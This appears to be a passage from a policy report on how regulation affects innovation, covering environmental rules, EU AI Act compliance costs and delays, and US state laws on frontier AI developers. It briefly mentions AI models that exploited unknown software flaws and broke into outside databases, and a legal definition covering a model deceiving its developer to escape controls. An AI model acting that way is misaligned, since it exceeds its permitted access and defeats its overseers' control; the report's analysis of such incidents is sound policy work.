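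That last result suggests that the new patents did not displace other research. But regulated firms filed only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by just under 1 per cent. The carbon price also fell almost to zero in 2007, after governments issued too many permits, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a high and stable price.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 studies of the strong form. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of factories, firms or industries. Both kinds of result could be right if a rule costs the polluter money but creates sales for the company that makes pollution filters. But comparisons between countries are less reliable, because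 rich, well-run countries tend to have both strict environmental rules and competitive firms.

Overall, the evidence supports the weak form much better than the strong one. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can prompt cleaner technology. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Standards did increase demand for electric cars, but subsidies and cheaper batteries helped too, and one cannot judge a rule by its most successful beneficiaries.

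Meyers and de Streel add that rules prompt innovation only where firms have a realistic alternative to develop or adopt. Carbon pricing worked partly because wind power, solar power and electric motors were already improving. Without such alternatives, it would have been little more than a tax. Meyers and de Streel also report that many studies find an inverted U, in which mild rules cost money without changing behaviour, stricter ones push firms to invent, and very strict ones drive firms out. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though its conclusions do not simply favour lighter rules.

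### Setting a goal or prescribing a method

An outcome-based rule, such as a limit on emissions, can cost less to meet than a prescriptive one that names the equipment. Suppose two factories must together cut their emissions by 40 tonnes. One can cut them for €10 a tonne and the other for €50. If the government requires the same filter at both and each filter removes 20 tonnes, the total cost is €1,200. If the factories can trade permits, the factory with the lower cost will make the whole cut for €400.

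The larger advantage of flexible rules is that they give firms a continuing reason to invent. Under a pollution price or a tradable cap, every extra tonne removed saves money, whatever the method. If a rule instead requires a particular filter, a factory owner gains nothing by removing more pollution once the filter is installed, and an inventor with a better method may have no customers until the rule changes. Such a rule may reward only cheaper versions of the approved equipment.

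David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) studies scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. Until 1990 the US government in effect required new coal plants to install them, and inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing pollution. After the 1990 law introduced tradable permits, new scrubbers removed more sulphur. The more flexible rule therefore improved the direction of invention, but the older mandate had also produced plenty of patents, and the number of scrubber patents peaked before trading began.

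This evidence is good but narrow. Governments seldom apply both kinds of rule to similar firms at the same time, so most comparisons are between different periods or countries. The 1990 law also tightened the limits, which makes the effect of flexibility hard to isolate. Prescriptive rules can help when companies need to agree on a common design. In the early 1990s Europe required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while American networks used several. Meyers and de Streel credit the requirement with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. They also note that critics expected the EU's rule requiring USB-C charging ports to block better designs, but that no better design seems to have appeared elsewhere so far.

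Flexible rules also need an outcome that regulators can measure, and privacy has no unit comparable to tonnes of sulphur. The GDPR is already flexible in form, since it requires firms to protect data with "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and leaves them to work out what those are. Demirer and colleagues point out that this makes the cost of complying vary from firm to firm. A small company without specialist lawyers may not know whether the method it has chosen is legal.

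Meyers and de Streel recommend broad principles backed by safe-harbour guidance. A firm that follows the guidance knows it has complied, but remains free to meet the goal in another way. The medical device results support giving firms this certainty, since approval times fell after the US regulator published clear guidance. Preserving firms' freedom to use other methods is harder, because cautious firms may treat the guidance as compulsory. A duty to make AI systems "reasonably safe" would raise the same problem as the GDPR, because regulators have no agreed unit for measuring AI safety that could replace a prescribed method.

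## What has been measured so far about AI regulation

Researchers know very little about how AI rules affect innovation, because most of the rules are too new to have had measurable effects. The most ambitious, the European Union's AI Act, became law in August 2024, but its heaviest requirements will not apply until December 2027. The existing evidence consists mainly of cost forecasts, company surveys, an experiment on American managers, and studies of the few weeks in 2023 when Italians lost access to ChatGPT.

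### The EU AI Act and its moving deadlines

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into some regulated products, such as toys. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to make clear that a machine is involved. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters or video games.

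A company that sells a high-risk system must use suitable training data, keep records, inform its customers, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the rules. Companies can do this check themselves for most stand-alone systems, but some products need an outside inspector, a requirement that comes close to prior approval.

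Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which developers use to build chatbots and other tools. The makers of these models must document them, summarise the training data and respect copyright. The duties are stricter for makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Negotiators reached a provisional deal to postpone them in May 2026, and ministers adopted the final text on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The EU published the amending law on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

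| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI made to create non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
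| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, explains that legislators wanted technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had complained in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that would supervise companies. Small firms therefore had to either guess what compliance meant and risk expensive rework, or hold back products until they could find out.

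The European Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once the supporting standards were ready. The final law set fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

Three political scientists, Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein, argue that the problem is the design of the EU's AI Act. Their study, summarised in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* (2026), describes a "rigidity trap". The EU tried to anticipate harms before anyone understood them well, and took years to agree on a comprehensive law. Changing such a law in response to evidence takes so much political effort that removing parts of it is easier. They think American states, which mostly regulate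 one problem at a time, can learn more from experience and copy what works elsewhere.

The delay supports part of this argument. Legislators postponed the high-risk dates because preparations were late, and no one yet had evidence on how the duties worked. But the university's summary overstates the change by describing the Act as "replaced". The 2026 law amended the Act, kept its risk tiers and added two bans, so legislators could tighten it as well as loosen it. The comparison with the United States also omits that a company selling nationwide there may have to follow many different state laws.

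### Where the cost estimates come from

The best-known figures for the cost of the EU AI Act come from one forecast. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission how much staff time each duty would take, using standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and added the cost of outside data, services and new staff. Assuming that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the five main requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the development cost. Accuracy and robustness were the most expensive requirement, at €10,733, and training data the cheapest, at €2,763.

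When Renda and colleagues applied this figure to the whole economy, they assumed that only 10 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. They also subtracted about 36 per cent for learning over time and for work that companies would do anyway, such as testing accuracy. Their estimate was €726 million for European firms in 2025, or €1.45 billion with conformity assessments included.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, published a much larger total in 2021. Its analyst Mueller estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Renda's institute, the Centre for European Policy Studies, replied that he had probably applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, without making either reduction.

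The arithmetic supports that explanation. Ten per cent of €10.9 billion is €1.09 billion, and subtracting 36 per cent leaves about €0.7 billion, close to Renda and colleagues' figure. Their yearly compliance costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments, compared with Mueller's €31 billion.

Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. For that to happen, the Act would have to deter spending on AI in general, but it places few or no requirements on most AI systems. He argued that more than a third of the economy outside finance, by value, was in "high-risk" sectors. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, software that grades students is high-risk, but most other school software isn't.

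But the 10 per cent is also an assumption, and the Commission's own range was 5 to 15 per cent. In WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said the debate depended on this share. He was right, since doubling the share doubles the cost.

The second dispute concerned small firms. Mueller's estimate that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000 seems to combine the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, with €71,400 for a year's upkeep. He concluded that the Act would consume about 40 per cent of the profit of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the comparison, assuming a profit margin of 10 per cent. But most of the €400,000 is a one-time cost. In later years, upkeep would take about 7 per cent of the firm's profit, which is still a substantial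 burden.

According to WIRED, Commission staff said they had left quality management systems out of their assessment because most companies making AI systems already had one. But Renda and colleagues' study describes small firms as less likely to have one, so the €1.45 billion total omits what may be the largest cost for a small company. The total also overstates some costs by assuming that an outside body examines every high-risk system.

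In 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article by the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE in The Parliament Magazine, still put the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure is almost the same as the €319,000 at the top of Renda and colleagues' range for a firm of that size.

ITIF's newer paper, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), bases its case on market shares and maximum fines. American companies supply most of the general-purpose models used in Europe, so they carry most of the burden. Fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, which for Microsoft would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it was expected to earn from AI. But that maximum applies only to banned practices, and a company that obeys the law pays no fine. The risk of a fine may still discourage a cautious firm, but the size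 of the fine does not indicate the cost of compliance.

### One system at a small firm and at a large one

Renda and colleagues' figures allow a comparison of what one high-risk system costs a small firm and a large one. The small firm has 50 employees, no quality management system and one high-risk product. The large firm makes 20 such products and spreads the cost of its quality management system across them. The comparison uses the low end of each estimate and assumes that the large firm's quality management system costs €1 million in the first year, about four times the estimate for a firm with 100 employees.

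| First-year cost per AI system | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the five requirements | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| Documents and outside review | €10,000 | €13,000 |
| Quality and security management, audits and oversight | €206,000 | €50,000 |
| Total | €245,000 | €92,000 |

For the small firm, compliance costs more than the €170,000 it takes to develop an average system. The gap between the two firms narrows after the first year. With €71,400 of yearly upkeep, the small firm would pay about €101,000 a year. The large firm would pay about €44,000 per system if its total upkeep were also four times the small firm's.

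Size matters this much because Renda and colleagues assume that half of the set-up cost, and all of the yearly cost of oversight and auditing, is the same however many staff a firm has. Their formula gives a first-year cost of at least €17,700 per employee in a firm of 10 and €2,600 in a firm of 100. MEI (2026), a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, calls the regulation a fixed cost and a real barrier to entry. Renda and colleagues also thought the initial expense might deter newcomers, but they expected the difference between small and large firms to become very small in the long run as competition pushed costs down. That depends on a market for cheap compliance services, which had not yet developed.

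The 50–50 split between fixed and variable costs was an assumption based on one expert's numbers. A small firm that already had a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year for upkeep and one product, before the cost of the five requirements. That is 26 to 37 per cent less than a firm starting from nothing would pay.

All of these estimates leave out costs that could matter more to innovation. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice, for which companies quoted rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. They also did not estimate the cost of waiting for certification, though they warned that qualified inspectors were in extremely short supply and seldom examined software. Their estimates predate the duties on general-purpose models.

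Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making regulated AI, which would lower total spending on compliance. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* says that counting only compliance costs leaves out effects on prices, competition, consumers' trust and uncertainty.

### What companies and investors have done

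The Commission's research centre accepts that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" about how the burden falls on different firms, in a passage quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. Companies can react to a law before it applies, as app developers and investors may have done with the EU's privacy law, but such reactions are hard to detect in the available data.

Investment totals depend too heavily on a few deals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of Europe's AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single entry in the data. In the EU's 27 member states alone, the share was 28 per cent, and investment had not risen back above its 2021 level. If the Act had stopped a tenth of small startups from raising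 money, one big data-centre deal could hide the loss in the totals.

The timing doesn't make the Act's effect any clearer. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and interest rates rose sharply the next year, which hurt venture capital everywhere. In the typical country among the 27 it covered, an AI hiring index turned negative between 2021 and 2023, then reached 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025, after the Act had become law. The fall and recovery more probably reflect the wider technology slump and the boom that followed ChatGPT than the proposal and passage of the Act.

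Companies report that regulation harms them. ACT | The App Association, an industry group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. It blames European rules for slower access to the newest AI models, delayed launches and higher costs. Meta (2026) told the Commission that it had delayed products, limited features and never launched some services in Europe. Both accounts are useful evidence that companies change their plans, but both organisations want lighter rules. Meta's complaint also covers EU digital law in general, and delays that companies blame on privacy or competition law would have occurred without the AI Act.

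Italy's ban on ChatGPT allows a cleaner comparison, though of a different kind of measure. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing European privacy law. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it made changes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The first version of their paper reported that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around internet blocks.

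A later version of the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban used a larger sample and found a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. Because the ban came suddenly, a weak Italian economy is unlikely to have caused these changes, but the two versions differ on whether the ban harmed output at all. A month without one product mainly shows how quickly users look for a way around a ban, and reveals little about whether permanent rules discourage companies from developing new products.

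### Managers told about possible AI rules

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, ran the most direct test of how AI rules influence business plans. They surveyed more than 1,000 American managers in health care, transport and retail, and randomly assigned them different texts to read. One group read about a general AI law modelled on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made large firms assess their own systems. Other groups read about their industry's regulator, existing law such as negligence and civil rights, or California's privacy law. The control group read about AI's promise and concerns over bias, safety and privacy, but nothing about regulation.

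Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16 per cent fewer business processes, a drop of about half a process from the average of 3.4. Reading about rules from an industry regulator had a smaller effect. Managers also shifted about 3 per cent of their AI budgets to planning and strategy, mostly from staff training and software purchases.

Responses varied by type of firm. Intentions to file patents rose in health care and fell in retail. Firms with revenue below $10 million cut their adoption plans most, although the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only firms with at least $50 million in revenue or personal data on more than a million people. Either small firms expected the rules to reach them eventually, or the mention of regulation alone discouraged them.

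In the published version of *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), each of the four texts about regulation reduced managers' plans to adopt AI, including one that reminded them of laws that already applied. Because that reminder added no new duties, at least part of the effect came from making managers think about legal risk. That part might fade once they knew what the rules required.

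All four texts also led managers to give more weight to safety, one of the purposes of regulation. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the four researchers' summary for Brookings, cautions that the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. The experiment also measured plans to use AI rather than to invent it. The summary suggests that rules could slow companies that buy AI while encouraging developers to invest in neglected areas such as safety, but the experiment did not test this. The managers answered before ChatGPT existed, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

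Random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence of causation than any of the investment data. But the managers made their choices minutes after reading a paragraph, with no money at stake.

### Why Europe's gap with America does not isolate regulation

Critics of the Act often point to America's lead in AI. US private investment in generative AI exceeded the combined total for the EU and Britain by $25.5 billion in 2024, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026). Nagrath cites a count of 40 foundation (general-purpose) models developed in the United States and three in Europe.

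The investment gap between the EU and the United States predates the AI Act. In 2016, venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). That was two years before the EU began enforcing its main privacy law and five years before the Commission proposed the Act.

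Other differences could explain much of the gap. European startups have fewer large investors to fund their growth. They also sell across 27 countries with different languages and national rules, while American rivals start with one large market. DIGITALEUROPE blames regulation, but it also lists among European companies' problems the different rules across countries and very high energy prices, which matter a great deal for training AI models. Mueller expected the Act to cause a brain drain, but European researchers were already moving to better-paid jobs in America.

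Some of these causes overlap with regulation. Differing national rules are themselves a regulatory burden, which a single EU law could reduce. Funcas argues that applying the Act promptly would give European startups a stable home market in which to grow before foreign rivals had fully adapted. If so, delaying the Act would delay that benefit as well as the burden of complying.

As with the privacy law, the United States is a poor control group, because the Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe. A comparison would miss any harm that fell equally on American and European companies. According to Nagrath, seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold are American and one is European. Several American states have also passed their own laws for the largest AI developers.

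As with the privacy law, the comparison could also exaggerate the harm if investors move money out of Europe. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that money would push down returns elsewhere, which would limit how much moves. Barriers to entry could also protect the profits of companies that succeed in Europe, making them attractive to investors while reducing innovation over time.

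Comparisons within Europe will be more informative once the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027. Researchers could then compare companies that sell software for screening job applicants with companies that sell similar office software outside the high-risk category. For the first eight months, the duties will cover stand-alone systems but not AI inside regulated products, so researchers could compare those two groups as well. Companies will probably prepare in advance, so researchers would need to start collecting data on launches, funding and abandoned projects before December 2027.

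## AI rules for the largest developers: disclosure, incident reports and audits

Three American states have passed laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers. These companies must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors, but they do not need permission to release a model. Of the AI rules that governments have adopted so far, these are probably the least likely to slow innovation for long. That judgment rests on simple arithmetic and on what happened under similar rules elsewhere, because nobody has measured the effects of these laws. California's took effect only in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois begin in January 2027.

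### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, calls it the most comprehensive state AI law of its time. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold for the EU's stricter rules on models. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

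Developers with revenue above $500 million a year, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons. They must also send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of the risks from using their models inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

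New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

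Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The three laws share their scope, definitions and main duties, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, suspects that the states coordinated them. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

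*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. The think tank usually favours lighter regulation, but Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What $10 million a year means to different companies

Most of the costs of complying are fixed. A company writes one safety framework and pays about the same for an audit of its safety practices whether it has a million customers or a billion. The cost of reporting on new models rises with the number of releases, but the largest developers were already publishing such reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks before any state required one, so they would have spent some of this money anyway.

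Cost figures for companies of this size are scarce. The highest figure in the GDPR surveys, $70 million, is at best a rough guide, because that law covers every use of personal data and the American laws cover only a few models. Suppose the three state laws together cost a company $10 million a year, enough to employ 25 specialists at $400,000 each. The table shows this hypothetical cost as a share of revenue.

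| Yearly revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Do the full duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 500% | No |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | Yes |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | Yes |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | Yes |

A cost five times its revenue would close the startup, but the revenue threshold exempts it from the full duties. In California, a startup with no revenue must still publish reports on its models and report incidents if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Few startups can afford to train such a model, and those that can are able to pay for the reports.

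A cost of 2 per cent of revenue matters to a company just large enough to be covered by the rules, especially if it is losing money. It is too small to change how much research the leading companies do. By itself, it would also cause only a one-time reduction, not a lasting fall in the growth rate.

Drug approval did lasting damage by shortening the time companies had to earn back their research costs, and the GDPR did so by making data more expensive to use. The state laws, by contrast, do not raise the price of data, computing power or any other input to research. Developers must have the report on a new model ready by release day, but even if this delayed each release by a week or so, models would improve at the same pace.

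The demand on specialists' time is a more serious problem. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and if a company has them write reports for three states, they have less time for testing. That would slow safety research more than model development.

OpenAI's lobbying is some evidence that large developers find the duties bearable. In June 2026 the company proposed that Congress write all three state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI probably wants to replace a growing number of state laws with one set of rules, so its support for these three laws is partly a way to avoid stricter ones. It is probably not trying to burden smaller competitors, since the three laws exempt most of them from the most expensive duties.

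AI made "striking advances" in the year after SB 53 passed, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). That rules out a dramatic slowdown but not a small one, because nobody knows how fast the models would have improved without the law.

### Companies near the threshold

A threshold can deter growth, as France's 50-employee rule does. In the hypothetical, a company that grows from $480 million to $528 million in revenue takes on a $10 million cost, about a fifth of the extra revenue. If its profit margin on new sales is less than a fifth, it would earn more that year by not growing.

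Few frontier developers are likely to face that choice for long. A company that triples its revenue every year takes about two weeks to grow from $480 million to $500 million, while one growing by 10 per cent a year takes about five months. Splitting the company would not help, because the law counts affiliated companies' revenue together.

A developer has more control over its computing power than over its sales, and could plan a training run to finish just below 10²⁶ calculations. California's law limits this by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. Companies competing for the lead also have little reason to accept a weaker model to save $10 million. Bunching below the threshold is more likely among companies further behind, and would appear as a cluster of models just under 10²⁶. Researchers can look for such a cluster if developers disclose how much computing power they use.

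### Thresholds that stay the same as computing gets cheaper

A fixed computing threshold will cover more companies over time. If a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $3 million in ten years. The revenue threshold would still exempt startups from the full duties, but a bank or carmaker with billions in sales could train such a model for its own use and legally count as a large frontier developer, even though its model would be far behind the best.

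Inflation also lowers the real value of the $500 million revenue threshold each year. At 3 per cent inflation, it would be worth about $277 million in today's money after 20 years. Legislators can fix this by indexing it to prices, as many tax thresholds already are.

Indexing the computing threshold is harder. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models. A law could define the frontier relative to the most advanced models, for example as any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest known training run. That would exempt the bank and the carmaker. But a moving threshold might also drop models that still need monitoring, because a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would be just as dangerous after more advanced models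 appeared.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If legislators are too busy to act, the old thresholds stay in place. It would be safer to let the threshold rise automatically on a published schedule unless the department found a specific danger in models below the new one.

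A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large companies instead of particular models, partly because measures such as computing power can quickly go out of date. Bank and insurance regulators already work this way. The method suits companies that release new models every few months, since one set of safety practices covers all their models. It still needs a threshold to decide which companies to regulate, so it reduces the problem of outdated measures but doesn't eliminate it.

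### When an audit becomes a permit

Illinois's auditors will examine how a company manages safety, and the company can keep releasing models during the audit. If a release had to wait for the auditor's report, the audit requirement would amount to prior approval. Supporters of the current laws have reasons to want that. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before allowing its deployment.

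In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would oversee independent auditors, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

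Readers of the draft describe its audits differently. Dunne compares them with product safety law and says an independent assessor would check a system before it reached the market. LawAI describes an auditing regime run alongside reporting duties, which sounds more like the Illinois law. Whether an audit must come before release matters far more to innovation than the auditors' fees. If a large developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and a new model adds a tenth to it, a three-month wait for an auditor would cost the developer about $1.25 billion in revenue, or 125 times the hypothetical compliance bill.

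Auditors are also scarce, and a shortage can leave developers waiting for their yearly audits. Legislators could keep this from delaying releases by requiring that the audit cover the company's practices over the past year, and that a late or critical report trigger a deadline for corrections rather than a halt to releases. Licensing several audit firms would also help. But an auditor who cannot hold up a release will find some dangers only after the public is exposed to them. Anyone who thinks the next model might cause a catastrophe would reasonably prefer the delay.

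### Do light rules grow?

The economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued in October 2026 that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, since overregulation would have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He based this on his belief that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that he gave no data for that belief and did not define how much regulation would be too much.

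Some data support him. The number of federal restrictions has rarely fallen, and AI laws have grown quickly so far. California began with a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025, New York shortened the deadline for incident reports in December, and Illinois added audits the following July. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which could limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and even how fast their models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills and says that SB 27 could seriously slow progress, as its sponsor intends.

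This sequence does not show that the first law caused the later ones. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier and that events changed this. Ziosi and colleagues describe some of those events, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. Legislators would probably have responded to such incidents even if SB 53 had never passed, though without its reports they would have known less about what went wrong.

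Governments have also weakened or delayed AI rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and Dunne reports that federal pressure led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back laws. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and its replacement, SB 53, was milder.

Cowen's conclusion also requires that delay not provoke a harsher first law. If it does, waiting ten years does not avoid ten years of burden, even if regulation always expands after the first law. A country that has no incident reports when a disaster happens may pass a licensing regime within months. Nobody has evidence on whether delay would lead to a harsher law, and the answer depends mostly on how dangerous the models turn out to be.

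Rules can also accumulate as more states pass similar laws. McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), and compares it to the tolls on the medieval Rhine. The number of pairs of state laws that could conflict rises from three with three states to 1,225 with fifty.

AI developers subject to three reporting laws could prepare one report instead of three if the forms matched. A company that must report to New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California within its 15-day deadline if both states ask the same questions. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that a platform financial regulators already use could carry confidential safety reports between states. A shared format would keep the added reporting cost of a tenth or twentieth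 state close to zero. It would not resolve differences in the conduct states require, such as conflicting limits on what a model may do.

The usual remedy for rules that outlive their purpose is a review date. A law could expire after five years unless legislators renewed it, and require the state to publish what the reports had revealed and cost. Many medical devices stayed in the strictest regulatory class for decades, which suggests why such reviews are needed. But a review can tighten a law as easily as relax it, and an approaching expiry date leaves companies unsure which rules will apply next. A long notice period before any change would reduce that uncertainty.

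### Cheap rules that change little

A rule can cost very little because it changes very little. The economist Roland Fryer criticised laws such as RAISE on these grounds in a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, summarised on the website of aritang. He argued that regulators cannot see how risky a company really is, and that these laws produce paperwork without revealing it because safe and reckless companies fill in the same forms. He proposed rules that would give companies an incentive to reveal their true risks.

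His criticism is partly right. Companies write their own frameworks and must by law follow what they publish, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague promises. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.002 per cent of $50 billion. In the hypothetical above, obeying the laws costs ten times as much as the maximum fine for one violation in California.

California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, except when a model deceives its developer to escape controls. An AI agent that broke into another company's database without hurting anyone might not count.

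The reports help separate safe companies from reckless ones, and they also inform the government. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. Audits help with this because an outsider can compare a company's framework with what the company does. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

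A theoretical paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), makes the stronger claim that weak rules can leave AI less safe than no rules. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026, and press coverage included PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026). The paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Each can spend money on safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

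In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, the profits are:

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by developer)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by deployer)²

The table gives the results without rules, with a minimum level of safety that binds only the deployer, and with minimums for both companies.

| Rule | Added by developer | Added by deployer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
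|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the deployer must reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the deployer will make up the difference. That saves the developer 0.0625 and costs it only 0.005 in revenue. With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe in this way. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.50 or more cannot make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, some weak rule on the deployer alone will backfire.

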